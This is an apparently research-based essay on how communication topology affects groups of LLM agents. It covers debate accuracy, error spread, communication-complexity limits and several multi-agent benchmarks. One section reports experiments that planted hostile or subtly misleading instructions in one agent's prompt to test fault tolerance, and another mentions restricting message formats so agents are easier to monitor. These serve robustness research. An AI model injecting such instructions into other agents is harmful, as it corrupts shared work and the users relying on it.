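| Chain | 83.0 | 88.3 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| Tree | 81.0 | 85.2 | 80.5 | 83.4 |
| Random links | 84.3 | 86.9 | 82.7 | 85.3 |
| Fully connected | 82.4 | 80.1 | 79.0 | 82.2 |
| LLM-Debate | 85.0 | 91.4 | 84.7 | 87.5 |
| EIB-Learner | 88.9 | 95.2 | 89.2 | 91.4 |

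(Accuracy in per cent. HumanEval is a set of short programming problems.)

The fully connected group did worse than the chain, the tree and even a simple vote, but this is not good evidence for sparsity. In LLM-Debate, the original debate procedure, every agent also reads every other, yet it scored more than five points higher than the fully connected group on average and 11 points higher on GSM8K. In Shen and colleagues' set-up the agents speak in turn, and each reads only agents that spoke before it, whereas in a standard debate they all revise at once. Such details evidently matter more than how many peers each agent reads.

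Removing parts of EIB-Learner also gives mixed evidence. Average accuracy on the three benchmarks in the table fell by 1.8 points without the network that simulates a chain, and by 3.6 points without the one that simulates a fully connected group. The program's accuracy therefore seems to depend at least as much on spreading good answers as on containing bad ones.

### When one agent is faulty

A chain of agents keeps errors from spreading only if other agents can make up for a faulty one. When Shen and colleagues planted hostile instructions in one agent's prompt, accuracy fell by as much as 11.8 per cent in simple topologies such as chains and trees, compared with 1.2 per cent for EIB-Learner.

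Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems, built on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4o. They either rewrote the agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or inserted mistakes into its messages. The tasks were programming, trick arithmetic questions, translation and judging which of two texts was better. In two systems the agents passed work one way down a line, in two they all exchanged messages, and in two a higher-level agent reviewed the others' work.

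Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in the linear systems, which were the sparsest, 10.5 per cent in the flat ones and 5.5 per cent in the hierarchical ones. The systems also differed in their roles, prompts and size (one of the flat ones had just two agents), so the figures can't isolate the effect of topology. Still, Huang and colleagues' explanation is plausible. The agent at the top of the hierarchical systems saw several versions of the same work and could spot the odd one out, whereas each agent in a line depends on what the previous one hands over.

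Self-collaboration is a linear system with an analyst, a coder and a tester. It scored 76.2 on the programming task, but only 43.3 when the coder was faulty. Huang and colleagues then told every agent to challenge work it thought was wrong, and added an inspector to read and correct each message. These checks on the coder's work brought the score back to 75.0 without adding any links among the original three agents.

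A sparse group arranged as a star has a different weakness, because every link leads to the same central agent. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) reports tests on groups of workers under a manager, some built with LangGraph, a software toolkit for agents. When the experimenters planted an error with the LangGraph manager, the whole group failed every time. An error planted with a worker could spread only if the manager accepted it. Huang and colleagues similarly found that scores fell further when the faulty agent gave instructions than when it carried them out.

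Extra links can also serve as backup when messages go missing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) compares flat, sequential and hierarchical groups of agents on the same tasks with the same communication faults, using three models. The flat groups had a large advantage when another branch already held the information in the lost message. When the fault occurred before the information reached that branch, the advantage was below 0.7 per cent.

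These results are consistent if the effect of cutting links depends on how many agents do the same work. In a debate, all six agents answer the question, so one agent's error is a single bad vote, and having fewer links limits its spread to the others. In a production line, only one agent writes the code, so cutting links leaves fewer agents able to notice its mistakes.

### Early experiments on people

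Psychologists began to study the question around 1950, when Alex Bavelas and Harold Leavitt at MIT gave five-person groups problems that required them to pool information, and controlled who could message whom. *Facts and Figuring* (Shore, Bernstein and Lazer, 2015) recounts that groups arranged in a star did better than groups with no centre. The person in the middle received everything the others knew and could send back the answer.

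Marvin Shaw found in 1954 that the star suited simple problems, where the central person only had to collect facts, while decentralised groups tended to do better on complex ones. But Mauk Mulder reported in 1960 that centralised groups did better on both kinds of problem once they had worked out how to make decisions through the person in the middle. New groups in a star often hadn't yet done so.

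Unusually, people in these experiments could use only one link at a time. Those with more links had to choose whom to write to, and a group without a centre could waste many messages on the wrong people. Shore and colleagues think this explains why the star performed better in the early studies, while denser groups tended to perform better in later coordination experiments, where people could use all their links at once. An agent in a debate receives all its peers' answers together, so it doesn't face the early participants' problem.

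### Copying and exploration

More recent research treats problem solving as a search through many solutions of varying quality. In a 2007 simulation by David Lazer and Allan Friedman, every agent held a complete solution and could either copy a neighbour's better one or try to improve its own. In well-connected networks, the agents soon all copied the best solution found so far. These networks did better at first, but their agents stopped exploring too early, and less connected networks reached better solutions in the long run.

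The long-run advantage was in the agents' average score. *Problem Complexity in Parallel Problem Solving* (2014) notes that Lazer and Friedman found no significant difference in the chance that at least one agent finds the best solution, though well-connected networks did slightly better. The case for fewer links is therefore weaker than the average score suggests for a team that needs only one good answer and can recognise it.

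Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tried something similar with people in *Collaborative Learning in Networks* and got the opposite result. In 256 online experiments, groups of 16 searched a desert map for hidden oil over 15 rounds. Players could see where their collaborators had looked and what they had earned. Groups did better in efficient networks, where information travels only a short way, even though Mason and Watts had designed the map with the features thought to favour inefficient ones.

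But every player had three collaborators in every network, so each network of 16 people had 24 links and a density of 0.2. Mason and Watts varied the arrangement of the links but not their number. Their experiment therefore contradicts the idea that slow communication is good for a group, but it doesn't show that groups need many links. If anything, it suggests that a communication limit would do less damage if a few of the permitted links connected distant parts of the group.

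*Impact of network structure on collective learning* describes a competition among statisticians and data scientists in which groups with inefficient networks found significantly better solutions in every trial. The result is hard to dismiss because the participants were skilled and the task was close to their real work.

The findings may differ because people copy one another in different ways. In the simulations reported in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance*, either well-connected or less efficient networks can perform better, depending on the copying rule that members follow. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary of the research, *What Makes Groups Successful?*, well-connected networks do better when members adopt the solution that most others propose, while less efficient networks do better when members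 copy the best performer. If everyone copies the best performer, a well-connected network makes the whole group identical almost at once, whereas following the majority requires several people to have found a solution before it spreads.

Debating agents don't quite do either. They can't copy the most successful peer, because nobody tells them who is right until the debate is over. They are closer to following the majority, which by this account would favour dense networks. But the simulated agents knew how good their own solutions were and debating agents don't, so a popular wrong answer can spread more easily among them. Lazer and Friedman's result depends on agents copying their most successful peer, so it is a poor explanation for why sparse debate works.

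*Copy or collaborate?* (2025) models people who can copy each other's solutions or work together to find solutions that neither would have found alone. Inefficient networks do better when people mostly copy, and highly connected ones do better when people mostly collaborate. In simulations lasting ten rounds, even one round of collaboration before any copying was enough for a fully connected network to beat one arranged in a line, on both the best solution found and the average. This suggests that the harm in dense communication comes from copying too soon. If so, delaying the copying may work as well as removing links.

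### Scientists who share evidence

The philosopher Kevin Zollman reached a similar conclusion about science in 2007 without assuming that anybody copies. The scientists in his model choose between two methods, such as two medical treatments, without knowing which is better. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better, observes how often it works, and updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are linked to.

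In this model, if the first trials of the better treatment go badly by chance and all the scientists hear about them, they may all give it up, and then nobody collects the data that would reveal the mistake. In a sparse network, some scientists don't hear the bad news and keep testing the treatment. Zollman found that sparser communities took longer to agree but were more likely to settle on the better treatment.

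In 2017, Sarah Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor replied in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that this holds only in a narrow range of parameters, where learning is difficult. The community and its experiments must both be small, and the two methods must be nearly equally good. Otherwise bad luck rarely lasts long enough to mislead everyone. For example, a treatment that works 60 per cent of the time will fail more often than it succeeds in about one in six experiments with ten patients, but in only about one in 60 with 100 patients. Outside the difficult range, nearly every community finds the better method, and densely connected ones find it sooner.

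This reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, and it also limits what one can infer about AI agents.

Zollman's effect can appear in small communities, such as a group of six debating agents. But debating agents usually run no experiments. They reconsider the same question with the same knowledge, so an agent that keeps disagreeing gathers no new data that could later prove the others wrong. Zollman's model fits better where agents test things for themselves, for example by running different versions of a program.

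### Finding facts and finding solutions

Shore and colleagues suspected that earlier studies disagreed because they didn't separate gathering facts from working out what the facts mean. To study the two separately, they gave groups of 16 people 25 minutes to solve a whodunit, in which they had to identify the attackers, target, place and time of an impending terrorist attack. Each participant started with two clues and could search for another once a minute, from a pool of 69 to 83. Participants could pass clues to the people they were linked to and see those people's current answers. They earned money for every minute that their registered answer was correct.

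The experiment compared four networks over 51 runs. In the "caveman" network, people formed four tight clusters of four, with a few links between clusters. The "hierarchy" had similar clusters arranged around a centre. The "rewired caveman" had nearly the same number of links as the caveman network, but some of them ran across the group instead of within clusters. The last network was a ring. By the formula used for agents above, the first three had densities of 0.23 to 0.24 and the ring 0.13. (Shore and colleagues' own table gives figures twice as high.)

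Clusters helped people gather facts because members could see what their neighbours already had and looked for something else. People in the ring searched more often than people in the caveman network, but wasted more of their effort. On average, the caveman groups found each clue about 4.0 times and the ring groups about 4.8 times, after adjusting for differences between rounds and sets of clues.

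Clusters had the opposite effect on interpretation. People in clusters copied their neighbours' answers more often, and when they copied, they were more likely to copy a wrong one. The caveman groups came up with about 35 different theories per run, compared with 41 in the ring and in the rewired caveman network. Li and colleagues worry about the same early agreement among language models.

The gain in facts outweighed the loss in theories. The caveman groups earned about $3.92 a minute between them in the baseline case, and the ring groups about 66 cents less. The rewired caveman groups earned 36 cents less than the caveman groups despite having one more link (29 against 28), so the number of links can't explain the whole difference. Nobody had time to find all the clues alone, so people had to share them. Shore and colleagues note that a variety of theories might have helped more on a problem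 with fewer facts to find and more ways to interpret them.

### When fewer links are harmless

Debate benchmarks test interpretation almost exclusively. Every agent receives the whole question and could answer it alone, so an agent with fewer links misses second opinions but no facts it needs. The same is true in Lazer and Friedman's simulation, where every agent has a complete solution, and in Zollman's model, where every scientist can try either method. The coders and testers in Huang and colleagues' production lines did need facts from one another, as did the people looking for clues, and in both cases the sparsest arrangement did worst.

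The arguments that sparse communication improves results also depend on a real danger that the group will agree early on a wrong answer. The question must be hard enough for the wrong answer to be popular, and the agents must be able to find or recognise the right one if left alone for longer. If most agents are right from the start, quick agreement does no harm and a sparse topology only saves tokens. Prolonging disagreement doesn't help if none of the agents can tell a good argument from a bad one, because they can still vote for the wrong answer.

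## Which tasks need many messages in principle?

Every agent in a debate has the whole question, so the agents don't strictly need to exchange messages. Chu and Shen note in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) that these exchanges mainly revise or reweight answers the agents already have.

In other tasks, each agent holds only part of the information, and none can find the answer without hearing from others. For some of these tasks, one can prove a minimum amount of communication, or a minimum time, that holds for any agents. If a topology doesn't allow for that minimum, better agents won't help. Communication complexity, the branch of computer science that Andrew Yao founded in 1979, studies these minimums.

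### The lookup problem

Yao's model has two parties, Alice and Bob. Each holds part of the input, and they want an answer that depends on both parts. The communication complexity of the task is the number of bits they must exchange in the worst case if they use the best possible method. There is no limit on how much computation either can do.

Some tasks need very little communication. Suppose Alice and Bob each hold a string of 0s and 1s and want to know whether the two strings together contain an even or an odd number of 1s. As the lecture notes *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) point out, Alice only has to tell Bob whether her count is even or odd. That takes one bit, however long the strings are.

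Looking something up can take far more communication. Alice holds a table of K bits, Bob holds a number between 1 and K, and Bob wants the entry at that position. If only Alice can send messages, she has to send the whole table, because she doesn't know which entry he wants. If she sent only K − 1 bits, there would be 2^(K − 1) possible messages for 2^K possible tables, so at least two tables would produce the same message. If Bob wanted an entry where those tables differ, he would get it wrong for one of them.

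Tolerating mistakes doesn't change the picture much. *Compression Barriers for Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) reproduces a proof that covers the case where Bob may be wrong a third of the time. More generally, if he may be wrong with probability ε, Alice's message needs at least

K(1 − H(ε)) bits, where H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε).

For a table of 1,024 bits, the minimum is about 941 bits if Bob may be wrong 1 per cent of the time, 544 bits at 10 per cent and 84 bits at a third. At any fixed error rate below one half, the minimum grows in proportion to the size of the table.

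If Bob can ask first, they need to exchange only 11 bits instead of 1,024. Bob sends log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits to name the entry he wants, and Alice replies with one bit.

The direction of a link can matter more than the number of links. In the production lines that Huang and colleagues tested, agents passed their work one way. An agent at the end of such a line can't ask for a missing detail, so the agents before it have to guess what it will need or send everything. Making the links two-way would leave the network's density unchanged under most definitions and could eliminate nearly all of that traffic.

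### Distance

With more than two agents, messages may have to pass through intermediaries. Computer scientists isolate this problem in the LOCAL model, where agents exchange messages with their neighbours in rounds, with no limit on message length or computing power. *Almost Global Problems in the LOCAL Model* (2018) explains that after R rounds, an agent can have received information only from within R links. *Local Computation* (2010) describes an equivalent situation, in which each agent knows everything within R links and must decide from that alone. Because the model has no other restrictions, any minimum number of rounds that follows from it is due to distance and not to weak agents.

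On a ring, an agent can hear from at most R agents on either side in R rounds, or 2R in total. In a ring of 100, an agent needs at least 50 rounds to hear from the other 99, and before then it can't be sure of an answer that depends on all of them. A star needs two rounds, and a fully connected group needs one.

The ring is slow mainly because of its shape. If every agent has three links instead of two, it can hear from three others in the first round, six more in the second and 12 more in the third. After R rounds the total is at most 3(2^R − 1), which passes 99 in the sixth round. The density rises only from 0.02 to 0.03, yet the minimum drops from 50 rounds to six. (This is the best that any arrangement of the links could do, and a bad arrangement could take far longer.)

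Asking also takes longer when agents are far apart. If Bob sits opposite Alice in a ring of 100, his question takes 50 rounds to reach her and her reply takes another 50. Alice could send the whole table without being asked in half the time, provided it fits in a message. A sparse topology can therefore lead agents to send unneeded information to avoid the wait.

In the LOCAL model, agents can solve any problem in as many rounds as the diameter of the network, because by then each agent can collect everything the others know. Distance alone can therefore delay a task but not make it impossible. But this assumes that messages can be any length and that one agent can read all of the group's information. Developers often split a job among agents because it is too big for one agent to read.

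### Bottlenecks

Once messages have a maximum length, one can find a second minimum by dividing the group in two and counting what has to cross. If m items must go from one side to the other, c links join the two sides, and each link carries b items per round, then the task takes at least

m / (c × b) rounds.

In *Tight Network Topology Dependent Bounds on Rounds of Communication* (2016), Chattopadhyay, Langberg and colleagues call this the communication bottleneck argument. Yao's model is the special case of a network with a single link.

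Sorting is a good example. Suppose 16 agents hold 100 randomly assigned invoices each and must sort all 1,600 by amount, so that the first agent ends up with the 100 smallest, the second with the next 100, and so on. The agents are arranged in a ring, and in each round every agent can send each neighbor one message containing up to ten invoices. If we divide the ring into two halves of eight agents, each half starts with 800 invoices, about 400 of which belong in the other half. Only two links join the halves, so at most 20 invoices can cross each way per round. Sorting therefore takes at least about 20 rounds, even though an invoice can travel between any two agents in eight rounds or fewer.

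Counting steps gives the same minimum without cutting the ring. An invoice has to travel four links on average, so all 1,600 need 6,400 steps. The 16 links can carry 320 invoices per round, counting both directions, so this takes at least 20 rounds.

The same calculation for other topologies gives a rather different ranking from the one that distance gives.

| Topology (16 agents) | Links | Diameter | Tightest bottleneck | Minimum rounds to sort |
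|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 16 | 8 | 400 invoices over 2 links | 20 |
| Star | 15 | 2 | 94 invoices over 1 link | 10 |
| Two-branch tree | 15 | 7 | 400 invoices over 1 link | 40 |
| Fully connected | 120 | 1 | 400 invoices over 64 links | 1 |

(These figures count only the movement of invoices. The agents also have to work out where each invoice belongs, which takes some further messages. In the fully connected group, a few pairs of agents would have more than ten invoices to exchange, so two rounds is more realistic than one.)

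The tree has a slightly smaller diameter than the ring, but sorting takes twice as long on the tree because all data passing between its two halves must use the same link. *Algorithms for a Topology-aware Massively Parallel Computation Model* (Hu, Koutris and Blanas, 2020) proves a general version of this result. For any link in a tree-shaped network, the worst-case sorting time grows with the amount of data on the smaller side of that link, divided by the link's capacity.

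The star does better than the ring, but each outer agent has to send about 94 of its 100 invoices to the central agent, which reads up to 150 per round and over 1,400 in total. An agent that could handle that many could probably have sorted the invoices by itself.

If the group only needs the total of all the invoices, each agent can add up its own 100 and pass on a single number, which the agents that receive it can combine with their own before passing it on. Every agent in the ring can know the total after eight rounds, compared with one round in a fully connected group. The ring causes some delay but no bottleneck, because no message comes close to its maximum length.

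So how much sparse links hinder agents depends heavily on whether they can condense information as they pass it on. Chattopadhyay and colleagues separate two classes of problem along these lines. In one, the method that needs the least communication is to combine results step by step up a tree, as when a group wants to know whether all its members share an item. In the other, each agent has to send its input, or a short fingerprint of it, to one place, as when a group wants to know whether any two members hold the same file. *SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a test of agents with divided information, grades its tasks by a similar standard.

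Reducing the time can also increase the traffic. In an example adapted from Chattopadhyay and colleagues, one agent has to send 10,000 bits to another, and each link carries one bit per round. A direct link joins the two agents, and so do 100 roundabout paths that are each 100 links long. Sending everything over the direct link takes 10,000 rounds and 10,000 transmissions. Splitting the bits among the long paths takes only about 200 rounds, but it requires a million transmissions because every bit crosses 100 links. With language models, each transmission would use tokens.

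### Questions that depend on earlier answers

Some tasks need few messages but need them in a particular order. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues, 2025) studies groups of agents that each receive an equal share of a long input. The agents are idealised Transformers, the kind of neural network behind today's language models.

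Finding a single fact in the input is the easiest case. The agent that has the fact reports it, the others have nothing to add, and the amount of communication stays the same however many agents share the input. Keeping track of something that changes, such as the position in a chess game after a long list of moves, takes more. Each agent can condense its own stretch of moves into one combined change and pass that on. The number of messages then grows with the number of agents, but the work finishes sooner because the agents condense their stretches at the same time. (The time saved partly reflects the limits of Transformers. Agents with unlimited computing power would have no need to share the work.)

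The hardest case for a sparse group is a question such as "Who is the boss of the friend of George?" One agent may know who George's friend is, and another may know that friend's boss, but the second agent can't help until it learns the friend's name. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues prove that the amount of communication grows with the number of steps in the question, and that in the worst case extra agents save no time.

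They allow any agent to broadcast to the whole group. On a sparse topology, the distance delay applies again at every step. Suppose a group of 100 agents has to answer a four-step question, and whichever agent knows the next fact sends the updated question onwards. A fully connected group needs at most five rounds, including one for the final reply. A ring may need 200 rounds if the facts happen to alternate between opposite sides. The agents could instead send all their facts to one agent in 50 rounds if messages were long enough, but that agent would have to read everything.

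Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also tested two Llama models on such questions, using a fixed procedure in which a manager sends out one step at a time. This procedure generally beat a vote among agents that each read all the facts, and its lead grew with the number of steps. With only four steps, the vote sometimes won. They suggest that each exchange adds a chance of error, and that when there are few steps this risk outweighs the difficulty of searching a longer text.

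They also prove that a single agent can reproduce the work of any such group with about the same total computation, though it may take longer. A task therefore needs messages only if something forces it to be split among agents, for example because the input is too long for one agent or because its owners won't let it leave their systems. If a developer split the task merely for convenience, a single agent can still do it under a communication limit.

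### What the messages contain

Agents can lose information through their choice of what to report, as well as through limits on links and message length. Chu and Shen give an example in which one agent knows which type of connector a customer ordered and another knows which type the supplier delivered. There are two equally likely types, and the type delivered is independent of the type ordered. Whichever type an agent sees, it correctly reports a 50 per cent chance that the order and delivery match. The agents learn nothing by exchanging only these probabilities, but they would know whether the two match if they exchanged the connector types instead.

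Chu and Shen measure the damage by log loss, a penalty that grows as a forecaster gives a lower probability to what actually happens. A forecaster who always answers 50 per cent has a log loss of log 2, or about 0.69, and one who is always certain and right has a loss of 0. Their reporting loss is

Δ = R(P) − R(U) = I(Y; U | S, P).

Here Y is the outcome, U is all the private evidence, S is what every agent knows, and P is the set of probabilities that the agents would report if they made no mistakes. R is the lowest average log loss achievable from S and the evidence in brackets. The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which is how much U still reveals about Y to someone who knows S and P. In the connector example, R(P) is 0.69 and R(U) is 0, so reporting probabilities loses all the information that U holds about Y.

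In other cases, probabilities are enough. If three sensors each detect a fault correctly 70 per cent of the time and err independently, a reader can multiply their odds. Starting from even odds, three warnings give (7/3)³, or about 12.7 to 1, which is a 93 per cent chance of a fault. Seeing the readings themselves would give the same answer, because each reading is evidence about the fault by itself, whereas a connector type is informative only when compared with the other.

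In their main test of this idea, Chu and Shen added capacity and temperature requirements to the connectors and ran 60 combinations of orders and products. A program that pooled the agents' probabilities got 44 right, while a final agent that received the specifications from the program got all 60 right. These figures were the same for all three models tested, two sizes of Qwen3.5 and a small Gemma model. Both Qwen models reported exactly the right probabilities, so better forecasts could not have closed the gap. Answering "incompatible" every time would do about as well as pooling, because only 18 of the 64 possible combinations are compatible.

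The formula also predicted the size of the loss. In nine versions of another task, the measured loss from exchanging probabilities was within 0.02 of Δ for the larger Qwen model. The difference was greater for the smaller model, because it made mistakes both in its probabilities and in reading the full evidence.

This matters for safety rules that restrict the form of messages. A developer might let agents exchange only scores or verdicts, since these are easier to monitor than free text and give agents less opportunity to plan together. Such a rule would not reduce performance in the sensor example, but in the connector example it would be as bad as cutting the link.

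### How close real agents come to the minimum

Chu and Shen also ran the lookup problem with language models. One agent had a manual with 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, another had the code of the entry it needed, and their messages could total at most 64 tokens. When the agent with the code asked first, both Qwen models answered all 100 questions correctly. They answered 74 correctly when a program that didn't know the code sent as many entries as would fit. Only seven fitted, and they included the right one in 29 cases. Both methods scored 100 when every agent knew the code from the start, so the difference came from not knowing which entry to send.

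But the advantage depended on a wasteful format that gave every entry its own label. Chu and Shen then packed the table into a short string of hexadecimal digits, each representing four entries. Even the 64-entry table now fitted within the limit, and the larger Qwen model answered all 50 sampled questions correctly without anyone asking first. This is consistent with the theory. The minimum amount to send grows with the table, but a table as small as 64 bits can fit easily in one message.

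With 1,024 entries, the packed table took up to 251 tokens. Chu and Shen raised the message limit to 256 so that all of it would arrive, but the larger Qwen model still answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. It answered all 25 when it could use 32,768 tokens of reasoning instead of 4,096. So the whole table had arrived, but the agent needed more reasoning to find the right digit. Asking first also gave 25 out of 25, with 28 tokens of messages, but the agents used about eight times as many tokens in total as the reader limited to 4,096 reasoning tokens, because three agents had to reason instead of one.

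The Gemma model answered 35 questions correctly when it asked and 37 when the program sent what fitted. Asking did not help because in 32 of 50 cases the question never arrived. The usual cause was an empty message from the agent with the code. In all 16 cases where both the question and the right entry reached the final agent, that agent answered correctly.

Limits on length can also cause errors when they are only slightly too tight. In the version of the connector task where agents spoke in turn, the first agent had 21 tokens and was advised to send at most two facts, although its three relevant facts would have fitted in 19. The two Qwen models got 50 and 53 of the 60 cases right. In every case a model got wrong, the messages lacked at least one needed fact, and the same model answered correctly once it had all the facts.

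## How much do agents lose when each holds part of the information?

When each agent holds part of the information, a group can fail because the topology keeps a fact from the agent that needs it. It can also fail when every agent can communicate with every other, if the agents don't mention the right facts, ask for them or draw the right conclusion. Only losses caused by the topology count towards the capability tax of a communication limit. Of four recent benchmarks, MAFBench compares topologies directly, AgentsNet tests agents on sparse networks without a dense one for comparison, and HiddenBench and Silo-Bench let agents communicate with anyone in the group.

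### The same agents on different topologies

MAFBench (2026) tests software frameworks for building groups of agents. In one experiment, only the topology changes, while the model, prompts and tasks stay the same. Agents read messages only from their direct neighbours and have no shared memory to get round the missing links.

The tasks come from distributed computing, the study of how separate processors can solve a problem together. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025) had already adapted them for language models in *AGENTSNET*. At the start, each agent knows its own name, its neighbours' names and the size of the group.

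- In consensus, all the agents must end up announcing the same value, either 0 or 1.
- In leader election, exactly one agent must say that it is the leader.
- In matching, neighbours pair up. No agent may belong to two pairs, and no two neighbours may both stay single.
- In colouring, each agent picks one of a fixed number of colours and must not share it with a neighbour.
- In vertex cover, the agents choose coordinators so that every link has a coordinator on at least one end, with no coordinator to spare.

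Consensus and leader election are global tasks, because a single distant agent can spoil the result. The other three tasks mostly require each agent to coordinate with its neighbours.

The experimenters ran groups of 4 to 100 agents in six topologies. In a small-world network, most links stay within a neighbourhood and a few reach across the group. In a scale-free network, a few hubs have many links. In a Delaunay network, agents sit at scattered points on a map and link to others nearby. With 100 agents, it has at most 294 links, about 6% of the possible links. The other three topologies were a chain, a hierarchy and a fully connected group.

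Sparse groups got more time. The maximum number of rounds was

T = 2D + 1,

where D is the diameter, so a message could cross the whole network and a reply could come back with a round to spare. Even so, only the fully connected topology reached consensus consistently. In leader election, a chain of eight agents and a hierarchy of 100 both failed. Each had a diameter of 7 and therefore 15 rounds, so lack of time alone does not explain the failures.

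A more likely explanation is that each relay adds a chance of error. A proposal reaches everyone first-hand in one round in a fully connected group, but takes seven rounds to reach the far end of the chain of eight. By then, some agents may be following a different proposal. In transcripts of their runs, Grötschla and colleagues found groups that settled on a strategy too late to carry it out, and agents that followed a strategy without telling their neighbours. Agents also tended to believe what their neighbours told them, including mistakes about the shape of the network.

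These are the MAFBench results for 100 agents.

| Topology | Rounds | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Tokens for consensus | Time for consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-world | 15 | 98 | 68 | 81 | 10.7 million | 17 min |
| Scale-free | 11 | 97 | 68 | 85 | 5.7 million | 12 min |
| Delaunay | 19 | 81 | 0 | 80 | 18.3 million | 23 min |
| Hierarchy | 15 | 98 | 66 | 72 | 8.3 million | 16 min |
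| Fully connected | 3 | – | 42 | – | 2.6 million | 15 min |

(Scores in per cent. The rounds are those for consensus. The experimenters left out chains of 50 and 100, which would have needed more than 40 rounds.)

A ring saved tokens in debate because it ran for about as many rounds as a fully connected group, but here the sparse groups ran for four to six times as many rounds and used two to seven times as many tokens to reach consensus. Agents in this procedure reread their whole conversation every round, so token use rises quickly as the conversation gets longer. The waiting time differed much less, probably because agents in the fully connected group had 99 messages to read and answer in each round.

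In MAFBench, coordination success falls from above 90 per cent to below 30 when the communication structure does not suit the task. Sparse links alone do not explain this drop, because with 50 agents the fully connected group scored only 24 per cent at matching, while the hierarchy scored 80.

That result is weak evidence against dense communication, because the fully connected group had three rounds and the hierarchy had 13. Adding links also changes the task, since agents may pair only with their neighbours. In a fully connected group of 50, each agent has 49 possible partners, and the one it picks may well have picked somebody else. In the colouring task, a fully connected group of 100 would need 100 different colours.

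Only consensus and leader election are the same task on every topology, and these are the tasks on which the fully connected group did best. The evidence is a single run of each configuration, scored as a pass or a fail. Single runs are noisy; the chain, for example, scored 50 per cent on matching with eight agents and 100 per cent with 16. The zero for the Delaunay network may not be real, since the results give exactly the same token count and running time for that run as for the Delaunay consensus run. The comparison is still some evidence, because the fully connected group kept its advantage as the groups grew. It is probably the most direct sign so far of a capability tax on global agreement, but it is too weak to support an estimate of the tax's size.

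### How much depends on the model?

MAFBench also concludes that neither more rounds nor a more capable model can make up for a bad topology. Its experiment kept the model fixed, so it can't establish the claim about model capability, and the original AgentsNet results count against that claim, at least for small groups.

Grötschla and colleagues tested ten models on 27 small-world, scale-free or Delaunay networks of 4, 8 or 16 agents. Global tasks again ran for 2D + 1 rounds, and local tasks for four to six. A group scored only if its whole solution was correct.

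| Model | Consensus | Leader election | Colouring | Matching | Vertex cover | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 89 | 62 | 75 | 73 | 80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 96 | 58 | 55 | 40 | 70 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100 | 100 | 39 | 55 | 50 | 69 |
| o4-mini | 92 | 92 | 22 | 33 | 27 | 53 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 99 | 86 | 5 | 12 | 22 | 45 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 67 | 38 | 21 | 30 | 13 | 34 |
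| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 69 | 19 | 14 | 18 | 8 | 26 |

(Percentage of runs solved, for seven of the ten models.)

Gemini 2.5 Flash solved every consensus and leader election task it was given, so groups of up to 16 agents were able to agree despite sparse links. Claude 3.5 Haiku elected a leader in fewer than one run in five under the same conditions, so the choice of model evidently matters a great deal at this size.

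The consensus scores are weaker evidence of communication than they look, because the agents can agree on either value. If every copy of a model tends to say 1 when in doubt, the group agrees without anyone reading a message. Leader election is a better test, because identical behaviour produces either no leader or several. The agents can solve it easily by electing the one whose name comes first in the alphabet, with everyone passing on the alphabetically earliest name they have heard so far. This takes only as many rounds as the network's diameter, but it can fail if a single agent doesn't pass on a name.

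Most models did worse on the local tasks, although these need less information from distant agents. All agents act simultaneously, so two neighbours that clash may both switch to the same new colour. AgentsNet also gives a group zero if even one pair of neighbours clashes. MAFBench gives partial credit on local tasks, so a group of 100 can score 98 per cent at colouring there.

Grötschla and colleagues also ran larger groups with Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheaper model. Success declined steadily from 20 agents upwards and was close to zero on all five tasks at 100. They did not run a fully connected group for comparison, so these results don't show how much of the failure came from sparse links and how much from the general difficulty of getting 100 agents to complete a task without a mistake.

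### When nobody mentions the crucial fact

In *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, Li, Naito and Shirado (2026) used HiddenBench to test whether a group of agents could combine what its members knew. Every agent could take part in an open discussion, so topology did not restrict communication.

Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the design in social psychology in 1985. A group has to choose between a few options. Some facts go to every member, and each of the remaining facts goes to only one. The shared facts favour a wrong option, and the right one becomes clear only when members combine their private facts. Nobody tells the members that the others know different things.

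In one example, four agents have to decide where to evacuate people. West City is across a bridge and has hotels with supplies. East Town is beyond a tunnel and has a shelter and volunteers. North Hill has a school with little privacy, and a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to it, though a driveway also leads there. All four agents know this much, and it makes North Hill look like the worst choice.

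Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't. The first knows that the river is just below the bridge, and the second knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Together, these facts rule out the bridge. The third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a huge fire has blocked the truck. These facts rule out the tunnel, which leaves North Hill. No private fact is alarming enough to settle the matter alone, so an agent that doesn't realise that only it knows a fact has little reason to mention it.

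Li, Naito and Shirado ran 65 such tasks with 15 models. After discussion, the agents chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for a single agent with all the facts.

The single-agent score is high partly because of how the tasks were made. GPT-4.1 wrote 57 of the 65 tasks, and the researchers kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents got right at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. This makes the tasks a clean test of how well agents pool information, but the size of the gap is weak evidence of how often crucial facts are divided this way in real work.

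The results varied widely by model. Gemini 2.5 Pro's agents scored 67.1 per cent after discussion, 45 points higher than before it. GPT-5 Nano did not improve. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning scored 75 points lower after discussion than when it had all the facts, so a model that makes good decisions with full information evidently may not be good at discussion.

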